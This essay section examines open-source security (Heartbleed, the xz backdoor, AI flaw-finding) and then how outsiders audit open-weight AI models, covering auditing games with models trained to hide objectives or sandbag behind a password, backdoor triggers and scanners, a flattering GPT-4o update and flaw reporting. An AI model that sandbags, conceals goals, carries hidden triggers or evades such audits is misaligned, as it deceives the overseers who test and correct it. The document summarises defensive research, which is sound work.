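Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested Linus's law in 2009 on the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, a commercial edition of Linux. They compared each file's history with the vulnerabilities found since that version's release. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times more likely to have a vulnerability than other files, according to the paper's abstract. They repeated the study in 2010 with newer Linux data and two more open-source projects, the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark. In all three projects, files that at least six developers had changed were at least four times more likely to be vulnerable.

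*Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011), Meneely's doctoral dissertation, includes data on 16 months of Linux work by 557 developers on 10,454 files, of which 284 were vulnerable. Among files with nine or more developers, 44.4% were vulnerable, compared with 2.9% of the others. But files with nine or more developers accounted for only 9.5% of all the vulnerable ones.

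These figures don't show that extra developers cause vulnerabilities, though they do look bad for Linus's law. Developers had changed the average vulnerable file about 14 times in those 16 months, compared with only 4 times for the average file without a known vulnerability. Complicated, important files attract both changes and mistakes, and probably also people looking for flaws. Developers who change a file also don't necessarily read it critically. One of Meneely's results even supports Raymond. Files were more likely to be vulnerable when separate groups of developers had worked on them without otherwise working together, which suggests that people missed flaws when they weren't checking one another's work.

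A 2014 study of Chromium, by Meneely and seven colleagues, came closer to measuring how many people scrutinise the code. They examined 159,254 code reviews, in which developers check a change before accepting it, and 667 vulnerabilities that the reviewers had missed. Files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size. Files whose reviewers had previously helped to fix vulnerabilities were less likely to be vulnerable. Chromium's developers may have sent risky changes to more reviewers, which would explain the first result. The second would make sense if finding security flaws takes specialist skill, since a few experienced reviewers would then be more useful than many inexperienced ones.

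In *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, Schryen (2011) compared eight open and nine closed products, all widely used, choosing pairs with similar functions such as Firefox and Internet Explorer. He used the US government's database of published vulnerabilities and checked by hand whether the maker had released a patch for each one. The typical severity score was 5.7 out of 10 for open products and 6.8 for closed ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The median open product had no patch for 17.6% of its vulnerabilities, compared with 30.4% for the median closed product. The closed products varied more. Microsoft had left about two-thirds of the published vulnerabilities in Internet Explorer 7 unpatched but only 4% of those in Office 2003, while no open product had more than about 26% unpatched.

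Schryen concluded that the maker's policy mattered more than whether the code was open, although open development seemed to prevent the worst neglect. His data could include only published vulnerabilities, so a product that nobody examined would look safe. In 12 of the 17 products, people kept reporting vulnerabilities at a steady rate for years. He also cites a study of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, in which half of the vulnerabilities present from the start survived for at least 2.6 years. That is hard to reconcile with Raymond's claim that problems are found quickly.

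### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. In 2012 its developers released a version with a feature called a heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check whether the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent thousands, and receive whatever was next to the message in the server's memory, possibly including passwords and encryption keys.

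Flaws in public code can go unnoticed when few people read it. The OpenSSL flaw known as Heartbleed lasted for two years before researchers announced it in April 2014, although anyone could read the code and much of the internet depended on it. OpenSSL had many users but very few people working on it.

The repair was simple, and OpenSSL published it on the day of the announcement. Anyone could test a server for the flaw over the internet, so researchers could measure how quickly the repair spread. Kudelski Security's *heartbleed lets patch the internet* (2014) reports scans of the whole public internet on four consecutive days. The company counted 1,762,470 vulnerable servers on 10 April and 1,465,879 on 13 April, a fall of about 17%. The count fell by about 164,000 on the first day but by only 36,000 on the last, a Sunday. According to Censys' *heartbleed bug health report* (2014), 5.2%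 of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites were still vulnerable on 16 April.

Errata Security, another company, tracked the problem for longer. It found 600,000 vulnerable systems when the news came out and about 320,000 a month later, according to TechRadar's *Heartbleed vulnerability still affects 320k servers*. These totals are much lower than Kudelski's, and Errata warned that firewalls and a congested connection had probably hidden some servers from it, so the trend is more reliable than the totals. Operators secured almost 300,000 servers in the first month but only about 9,000 in the second, according to Constantin (2014) in *Despite patching efforts 300K servers are still vulnerable to Heartbleed*. Constantin expected many of the remaining servers to stay vulnerable for a long time. HotHardware's *Over 300,000 Web Servers Still Vulnerable to the Heartbleed Bug*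 blamed incompetent administrators. Some of these servers may also have been old equipment that nobody maintained.

Google, Facebook and most other large sites had installed the patch almost immediately, so the share of people protected was probably much higher than the share of servers. Even so, about half of the vulnerable servers in Errata's scans were still unpatched after two months, although the flaw was the best-publicised of its time and the patch was freely available. A patch also could not recover anything attackers had already taken, so operators who feared that someone had copied their encryption keys had to replace the keys too.

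### The xz backdoor

Heartbleed was an accident, but in 2024 an attacker used a project's openness to plant a flaw on purpose. The target was xz, a small compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. One volunteer had maintained it for years. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began submitting useful improvements. Other accounts complained that the maintainer was too slow and urged him to accept help, and Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish new versions.

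Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of the compression software XZ Utils, released in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let anyone with the attacker's secret key run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a distant machine. The attacker had hidden the harmful code in files that looked like test data. The instructions that activated it were only in the packaged release, not in the public repository where a reader would normally look.

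Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also works on the open-source database PostgreSQL, discovered the xz backdoor by accident. He noticed that SSH logins on his test machine were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than before. He traced the delay to xz and announced the backdoor on a public security mailing list on 29 March, about five weeks after version 5.6.0 came out. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used editions of Linux, but not the stable versions that most servers run. The Debian and Fedora maintainers quickly went back to an earlier version of xz.

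Openness allowed the attack to get as far as it did. A stranger could earn control of a project in public without anyone knowing who they were, and the only person who could check their work was overstretched. No one reading the code caught the backdoor before release. But openness also helped Freund once he noticed an unusually slow login. He needed nobody's permission to investigate another project's software, and within days other people had analysed the backdoor and published their findings. With a closed program, he could have done little more than report the problem to the manufacturer and wait.

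We can't assume this outcome is typical. Freund might never have looked if the backdoor had been a little faster, and nobody knows how many similar attacks have gone unnoticed. The result also depended heavily on the last steps of the process. Debian and Fedora could withdraw the bad version through the same channel that had delivered it, before most of their users had installed it.

### Old flaws and AI tools

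In 2026, AI tools began to find flaws that human readers had missed for decades. OpenSSL released fixes for twelve vulnerabilities that January, and the security company Aisle said that its AI system had found all of them, including some in code from the late 1990s. OpenSSL had received more money and much closer attention since 2014, when the Heartbleed flaw was discovered in it.

Anthropic followed in April with results from its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, whose developers are known for auditing their code with unusual care. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. Both companies sell AI systems and had an interest in impressive results, but the developers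 confirmed and repaired these flaws, so there's little doubt they were real.

The OpenBSD flaw is evidence against a literal reading of Linus's law. Skilled people had been able to read the code for 27 years, and the flaw was not shallow to any of them. The flaw is much less surprising under Anderson's model, which predicts that a well-tested program will still contain many flaws that are each very hard to find. A flaw that takes an average of a million hours to discover has a 90% chance of surviving 100,000 hours of testing.

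But the discoveries also support Raymond's reasoning. He argued that additional testers help because they bring different abilities, and an AI model is a different kind of reader. It doesn't get bored with device drivers or old file formats, which removes one of Anderson's main reasons for doubting volunteers. Because the code was open, Aisle and Anthropic could examine it without asking permission. The results weaken the belief that human readers had already made this software safe, but they support giving more readers access, provided that some of them are good enough.

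Attackers can use the same tools, however. In Anderson's calculation, a model that makes searching ten times faster for everyone has the same effect as publishing the source code. The two sides' gains cancel out in the long run, but at first the attackers' rate in the earlier example would jump from 0.1 to one flaw an hour, because the program has only been tested with the old methods. It therefore matters who searches first, which is why Anthropic initially limited the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. If models become good at reading compiled code, λ will also shrink, and keeping source code secret will protect a program less.

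Torvalds told Raymond that finding a problem was harder than fixing it. AI tools may have reversed that. When Anthropic announced its results, developers had patched fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities the model had found. Somebody still had to check each report, write a fix that didn't break anything else, and get it to the people running the software. Much of that work fell to the same small groups of maintainers as before.

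## What outsiders can find in a set of weights

The AI tools that found old flaws in OpenSSL and OpenBSD had source code to search. Someone who examines an open-weight model instead has billions of numbers that no programmer wrote. The record of open-source software therefore can't show whether outsiders will find flaws that a model's developer missed.

### Why weights are harder to read than code

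One missing check in OpenSSL's code caused Heartbleed. A programmer who knew where to look could point to the place, explain the error, and predict what a server would do when an attacker stated a false length.

Weights do their work together. An artificial neuron, one of the small units that make up a model, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function f:

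output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ).

Anyone can look up w₁ in a downloaded file. A value of 0.013, for example, would show how strongly the neuron responds to one input, but that input usually comes from other neurons, whose outputs depend on thousands of further weights. The same weight may also affect answers about cooking, tax law and programming. The file contains no line such as "refuse to help with a weapon" that a reader could check and correct.

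People who have a model's weights can copy them exactly, compare two versions number by number, change them, run the model on any input as often as they like and record every intermediate result. But nobody can work out from the numbers alone everything the model will do in untested situations.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, sees a basic difference between open-source software and open AI models. He told Wired that open source works well for operating systems, but that people can't scrutinise AI models in the same way (reported in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta wants an open AI world. Is that a good idea?*, 2024). Dario Amodei makes a narrower objection, which doesn't compare weights with code, in Anthropic's July 2026 reply to the Microsoft letter. He disputes the letter's claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. He thinks the opposite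 is at least as likely, and wants tests before release to settle such questions. He accepts that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are valuable to researchers.

Defenders of open weights can accept Hinton's point about reading and still argue that weights allow experiments that an online service does not. A service normally returns only finished text, and its operator can limit requests, refuse unusual ones, close a researcher's account or replace the model halfway through a study. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) is frank about the dangers of open weights but agrees that publishing them allows more open research and testing. It cites DeepSeek-R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best of its time.

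### Testing behaviour

The simplest way to examine a model is to give it inputs and see what it does. Outsiders can do this even when a model is closed. According to Casper and colleagues, outsiders found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o had made it excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm.

A test shows what a model did with one input. Suppose that testers draw n prompts at random from ordinary use and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

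p ≈ 3/n,

so the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After a million clean tests, the model might still fail three times in a million. If people sent it a billion requests a day, that would be 3,000 failures a day. Trying every possible input is out of the question. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ different prompts that are only ten tokens long.

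The calculation also assumes that future use will resemble the tests, which is a poor assumption when attackers deliberately choose unusual inputs. And a model can pass every test even if it isn't the one its developer published. In their joint guidance, quoted by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that no amount of behavioural testing can establish what a file is.

Having the weights makes this kind of testing more powerful. A researcher can begin an answer and make the model continue it, or have the model continue plain text outside the usual conversation format. The operator of an online service can block both techniques. A researcher who has a copy of the weights can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model.

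### Studying the internals

While a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, the activations change with each prompt, so they contain information about what the model is doing with that prompt. Someone who runs the model can record the activations and alter them to see how the answer changes.

Researchers have several tools for interpreting a model's activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect something from them, such as whether the model is being deceptive. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks them into features, which ideally correspond to recognisable ideas such as legislation or French text.

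These tools can detect a pattern without showing what causes a behaviour. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German whenever a prompt contained a certain sequence. Features from sparse autoencoders distinguished the prompts with this sequence almost perfectly, but some of the features that detected it did not control the switch. Removing other features could suppress the change of language, and activating some of them could produce French or German without the sequence.

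This was a favourable case because the researchers knew in advance what the behaviour was and what triggered it. An outsider who downloads a new model usually knows neither, and has to decide which of a great many features to examine.

### Inspecting the training data

Training data can show what a model had the opportunity to learn. Few developers publish this data, but when they do, as with OLMo, researchers can search it for the source of a strange answer and check whether it includes the questions in a test.

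Developers train models on trillions of tokens, which is more than anyone can read. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 5,000 years to read one trillion. In practice, researchers have to use software to search the training data for particular words or kinds of text, so they need some idea of what they are looking for.

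Even someone who had read all of a model's training data could not predict all of its abilities. Casper and colleagues describe how abilities emerge from training data as unclear. Models can piece together general knowledge from information spread across many texts, so a dangerous ability might come from documents that each look harmless.

Outsiders often lack the information they need to judge attempts to filter training data. Some researchers have greatly reduced what models know about biological dangers by removing relevant text before training. But one form of filtering that another group applied to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was ineffective. Casper and colleagues find such results hard to compare because developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to do it. They conclude that a science of managing these risks needs openness about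 methods and evaluations as well as weights.

### What auditors find with more access

An auditing game tests how well people can examine a model. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game with a model that had learned to exploit flaws in how its trainers scored it, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

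A later game was harder because it also included innocent models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK's AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic looked for sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true abilities during a test. A red team prepared five versions of open-weight models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which the auditors did not know. The other three performed normally, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

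A blue team of three or four people first had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the activations, but they couldn't train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one that was sandbagging and wrongly accusing all three innocent ones. A probe correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but probes also flagged innocent ones, and the team struggled to tell when to trust the probes.

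The blue team then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. Training helped them identify the sandbagging model they had missed, because its score rose sharply after it trained on an example of a correct answer. But the scores of innocent models sometimes rose too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. When the researchers examined the method further, they found that a single correct example from the relevant test was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models.

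Being able to train a model therefore mattered more than being able to look inside it. Some developers let customers fine-tune closed models through an online service, so outsiders can sometimes do this training without the weights, but only with the developer's permission. The game had only one blue team, and both sandbagging models were versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, so the scores are weak evidence of how often auditors would succeed in general. Taylor and colleagues also warn that performance locked behind a password may be easier to restore than the performance of a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

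*AuditBench* offers many more cases. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a tendency to invent citations. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to stop the model from admitting to it. An AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about its hidden behaviour each time. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

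The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only converse with the model. The most successful tool used another AI to write many varied texts for the model to continue, and raised the rate to 58.0%. Two other tools that generated varied inputs raised it to 53.2% and 51.6%, and none of the three used the model's activations.

Tools that used activations helped much less. For the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. Sometimes the agent had useful evidence but could not interpret it. For instance, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming competitions in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

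*AuditBench* reports success rates rather than search speeds, so we can't put its results into Anderson's formula for software. But they suggest that looking inside a model currently gives an auditor a much smaller advantage than reading a program's source code does. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often used its tools badly, so better agents may change this. But the hidden behaviours came from narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually in ordinary training.

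The best evidence that access to a model's internals helps comes from comparing two versions of a model. In a 2025 study described by Sheshadri and colleagues, Julian Minder and colleagues had an AI agent compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified what the fine-tuning was about significantly more accurately than an agent that could only prompt the models. Anyone can attempt this with a model adapted from published weights, because the original is available too.

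The sandbagging game and *AuditBench* both relied on open-weight models, even though their results cast doubt on the value of looking inside a model. Several *AuditBench* researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the team built it on Llama and Alibaba's Qwen and published the altered models so that other researchers could test their own tools. They could not have done that with a closed model unless its developer had agreed to publish the weights. Open weights have helped researchers learn how to audit models in general, and this may matter more than the flaws they have found in any particular release.

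### Searching for hidden backdoors

A backdoor in a model is a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears in the input. Whoever trains or alters the model can plant one, and normal use is unlikely to reveal it. Help Net Security reports that researchers have planted backdoors they believe almost no existing security tool would notice. A clean scan does not formally guarantee that a model has no backdoor.

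Scanners can nevertheless find some of them. In February, Microsoft (2026) described a scanner for open-weight models that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. It relies on three signs:

- The model pays attention to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its answers become unusually predictable.
- The model has often memorised parts of the data that taught it the backdoor, and can reproduce them.
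- Incomplete or slightly altered versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner does not have to guess it exactly.

The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how much they behave like triggers. Microsoft reports that it worked and raised few false alarms on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, but the leading open-weight models are far larger. The scanner also works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways is harder to find. Microsoft recommends the scanner as only one of several defences.

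Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation when they tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor of their own. Their alternative begins with a second model that they assume to be clean. They train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour, but not a hidden behaviour that none of those prompts set off. The researchers then give both models a new prompt x and add up the differences between them:

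s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − h′ₗ(x)‖,

where hₗ(x) and h′ₗ(x) are the activations of the suspect and the clean model at layer l. A high score means that the suspect is doing something its imitator never learned. Prompts on subjects close to the trigger also score highly, so an auditor can find the right area without knowing the trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues used this method to rank 518 groups of prompts and graded the rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect. One of their models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The method scored 0.78 for this model, while random rankings averaged 0.18. It scored 0.40 for a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase, compared with 0.17 for random rankings. When the researchers tried to train a backdoored model to evade the method, they could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor.

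They also looked for political censorship in Qwen2.5-7B, a model published by Alibaba in which they had planted nothing. Their method ranked sensitive political subjects much higher than chance would, scoring 0.54 with one measure of the difference and 0.30 with another, against 0.16 for random rankings. This outside discovery about a real model depended on access to its weights, although people can also detect censorship by asking a model about forbidden subjects.

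The results may somewhat overstate how well the method works. The researchers specified a few of the prompt groups by hand because those groups were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of ordinary prompts would contain similar groups, but it may not contain any that are close to an obscure trigger. An auditor also needs a second model that is free of the same hidden behaviour.

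It may even be possible to find a trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a calculation on the weights alone that picked out part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. This is a limited exception to the rule that nobody can read off what a model will do. The two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are tiny by current standards, and the method identifies a word or fragment, not how the model will respond to it. Khilar also reports that the method still fails on eight models designed to be harder to scan. The trigger ranked first in at least one part of the weights, but other candidates placed above it when the rankings were combined.

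These methods make the strongest case for opening weights to scrutiny, because customers of an online service could not use any of them. But open release also creates some of the need for them. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through several rounds of modification by different people, any of whom could introduce a backdoor. The trade publication AI News notes that Microsoft's scanner detects backdoors but doesn't remove them, so the main option for someone whose model fails the scan is to discard it.

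### Who looks, and whom they tell

A high download count doesn't mean that many people have examined a model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, according to Casper and colleagues, but most of the people downloading it presumably wanted to use it. Heartbleed similarly went unnoticed in OpenSSL even though the software had a vast number of users.

Those who examine models include academics, security companies, independent researchers such as Khilar, and government institutes. AISI and CAISI tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, for example, but its hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of tests, according to NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI. Attackers can also search open-weight models for weaknesses on their own computers without the developer noticing, and they have no reason to report what they find.

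An honest researcher who finds a flaw still has to report it to someone who can act on it. Reporting is the third of the six steps from flaw to repair in open-source software. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They conclude that flaw reporting for AI is decades behind flaw reporting for software.

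Many researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which flaws they covered. Some instead used social media to publish ways around a model's safeguards. Across 12 reporting systems, the forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems let people report anonymously. Some evidence is illegal to possess, such as model-generated sexual images of children, but few of the systems told researchers what to do in such cases.

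A flaw can affect models from several companies. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so the person who discovered the flaw has to contact each company separately, or some may never find out.

A 2025 paper by Longpre and others identified this fragmentation. *FLARE-AI* builds on it with a common reporting form for every kind of flaw. The form has six required fields, and further questions that depend on whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether a malicious person could exploit it. It produces a machine-readable report that the researcher can send to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. The system doesn't store the reports, partly because a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers.

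Organisations including Hugging Face and CERT, which coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, support the form. But Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The developers they consulted were Hugging Face, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Meta and NVIDIA. None is Chinese, although Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that most of the people they consulted were in North America and Europe.

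Moonshot, which develops the open-weight Kimi models, is outside that group. In 2026, Mindgard, a company that helps organisations defend their AI systems, said it had told Moonshot about a weakness in one of these models and had received no answer. CBS News also asked Moonshot for comment and heard nothing. Moonshot may have acted on the report without replying, and Mindgard has a commercial interest in drawing attention to weaknesses in AI models. But without an answer, neither Mindgard nor the model's users could tell whether anyone was working on a repair.

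Even if Moonshot had replied, the report would have reached only one of the parties concerned. Other companies may host the same weights, and other developers may have built new models from them that have the same weakness. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuned models, so for now whoever finds one has to work out who else needs to know.

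## Why released weights cannot be recalled or patched

A developer that learns of a flaw in a closed model can recall the model, so that nobody can use it any longer, or patch it, so that the repair reaches the copies already in use. After publishing the weights, a developer cannot do either alone. The developer can release a better version, but the people who hold the old one decide whether to replace it.

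### Two OpenAI models

Casper and colleagues recount that OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that the April 2025 update was flattering users and encouraging self-harm. Because GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's computers, users did not have to install anything or even know about the problem. OpenAI also didn't need to understand the flaw before acting, since it still had the earlier model. The rollback could not undo harm the update had already caused, and it happened only because OpenAI chose to do it.

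OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 open-source licence, according to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025). If outsiders had found the same flaw in that model, OpenAI could have deleted the files from its Hugging Face page and published a corrected version, but copies already downloaded would have kept working. Casper and colleagues accept that withdrawing a model can make it much less accessible, but they see no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies. The model's 3 million monthly downloads probably overstate the number of separate copies, because automated systems often fetch the same files repeatedly, but anyone with one complete copy could post the model again.

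Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe open-weight release as "one-directional" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are public. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its GLM models. Z.ai therefore has a commercial interest in open release, but it still accepts that nobody can reverse it.

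### Making a repair and delivering it

Programmers fixed Heartbleed by adding a missing check to OpenSSL's code. To fix a flaw in a model, its developer usually has to train the model further, then test it again in case the training damaged something else. Some flaws are hard to train away. Casper and colleagues note that developers find it difficult to remove or substantially change what a model has learned.

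Open-weight models have an advantage at this stage because others can fix their flaws even when the developer does nothing. If Moonshot ignores a report about Kimi, anyone with enough hardware can train a corrected version and publish it, whereas only OpenAI can repair GPT-4o.

A repaired model is much harder to deliver than a software patch. Debian and Fedora could withdraw the backdoored version of xz through the same channel that delivered it, but a downloaded model is a set of files that doesn't check for updates. A host can switch all its customers to a repaired model at once, which may cover most people who use the largest models. Everyone else has to hear about the new version, decide it is worth the trouble and download it. A company that has fine-tuned the old version also has to repeat that work on the new one and test the result.

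Fixing a released model can depend on separate decisions by a very large number of developers. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads and are the basis of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. If Alibaba repaired a flaw in Qwen, the maintainers of each derivative would still have to rebuild their own model. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a widely used base model can make many applications fail together, and that a fix works only where downstream developers adopt it.

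### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows what happens when a developer withdraws a model that people already have. Runway, a New York company, posted it on Hugging Face in 2022. Its training data came from LAION-5B, an index of links to about 5.8 billion online images, along with their captions. The German non-profit LAION had published the index for anyone to use.

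In December 2023, Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He searched the LAION-5B image dataset for child sexual abuse material. He compared digital fingerprints of its images with those of known abuse images, and used classifiers and similarity searches to find further candidates. The researchers did not view the material themselves. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they reported matches to child protection organisations, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible. The search found 3,226 suspected images, as 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reported, and outside experts validated about a third of them.

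These images were a minute fraction of the dataset. The Stanford researchers thought they probably made it easier for models to produce abusive images, but they were not the only cause. Researchers had previously assumed that a model could produce such images by combining what it had learned from adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023, *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*). Removing the illegal images from the training data might therefore not have been enough to make a new model safe.

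LAION took its datasets offline before the report came out, but people who had downloaded the index still had the links, and the models trained on the datasets were unaffected. Newer versions of Stable Diffusion made harmful images much harder to create, but Thiel found that version 1.5 was still the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. It was also part of other applications. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told O'Brien and Hadero, because many people had the model on their own machines. Thiel wanted reputable platforms to stop offering it for download.

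In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version of the dataset, with more than 2,000 of the suspect links removed. Thiel praised the improvement and called for the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images to be withdrawn, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The day before LAION's announcement, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page. David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked the company days earlier why the model was still available. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained and did not mention abuse.

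Other people soon put the model back on Hugging Face. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page offers an archived copy that Comfy-Org describes as identical to Runway's upload, and a second copy in a more compact number format. Comfy-Org gives ordinary reasons for keeping the model, such as testing old models. flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes another copy as a mirror of Runway's page, unaffiliated with the company. Another copy, posted by an account called ckpt, showed 9,410 downloads in a month on a page archived in April 2025. A year after Runway removed the model, the commercial host DeepInfra still had a page for it.

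Runway's decision may have put off some casual users, and programs that fetched the model from its page would have needed a new address. But the model was still easy to find on the same website. Withdrawing it, as Thiel had requested, would have required action from every platform and every person who had posted a copy.

Rebecca Portnoff of the child safety organisation Thorn suggested to O'Brien and Hadero that platforms could track misused models by their digital fingerprints, as they already do for abuse images. That would catch Comfy-Org's identical file. But a standard file fingerprint changes completely when any part of the file changes, so it would miss Comfy-Org's compact copy and any fine-tuned version. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images.

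### What licences and platforms can reach

A licence can forbid harmful uses, as Stable Diffusion 1.5's did, but most popular models have no such terms. Among the 500 leading models examined in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4% had permissive open-source licences, including 223 models under Apache 2.0. Another 17.8% had custom licences with rules on acceptable use, and Google's Gemma models, a further 3.4%, had a separate use policy. Apache 2.0 grants such broad rights that it leaves no legal room to restrict later users. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0, so if it discovered a dangerous use of the model, it could not rely on the licence to forbid that use.

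Restrictions are also hard to enforce where they exist. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that these licences are copyright licences, and courts may find that copyright does not protect models. It also cites an argument that a developer cannot sue someone who received the model from another licensee, and that the licensee has no duty to enforce the rules. Tse and colleagues add that people who post modified models often leave out the original restrictions. Companies will probably comply anyway, because breaking a licence exposes them to legal risk. The restrictions therefore have more influence on businesses that can be found and sued than on anonymous abusers.

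*On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) argues that developers may have good reasons to alter or revoke a model's licence after release, because they cannot foresee every misuse of the model or every failure of its safeguards. Revoking the licence might persuade a company to stop using the model, but it would not delete any copies of the weights.

Platforms can act faster than courts and can cite a licence as the reason. Hugging Face removed models related to China's leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, and its staff publicly cited a section of the underlying project's licence, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). These removals show that a platform can take down a model against its uploader's wishes. Tse and colleagues regard platforms and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining points of control after release. Both can check who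 their customers are and watch for abuse on their own services.

### What governments can reach

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The National Law Review reported in July that Fable had returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. The government had in effect recalled a closed model within a day, then allowed it back once its safeguards were stronger.

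Lawfare noted that Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the day after the order, with open weights and a permissive licence. The model was less capable, comparable to an American model from about six months earlier by CAISI's estimate, but no similar order could have switched it off. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece criticising the shutdown, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, argues more generally that an export control works only on something that exists in one place.

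Earlier American rules already reflected this limit. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a January 2025 regulation controlled exports of the weights of some advanced closed models but exempted any weights a developer had published. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration was not enforcing the earlier controls on model exports.

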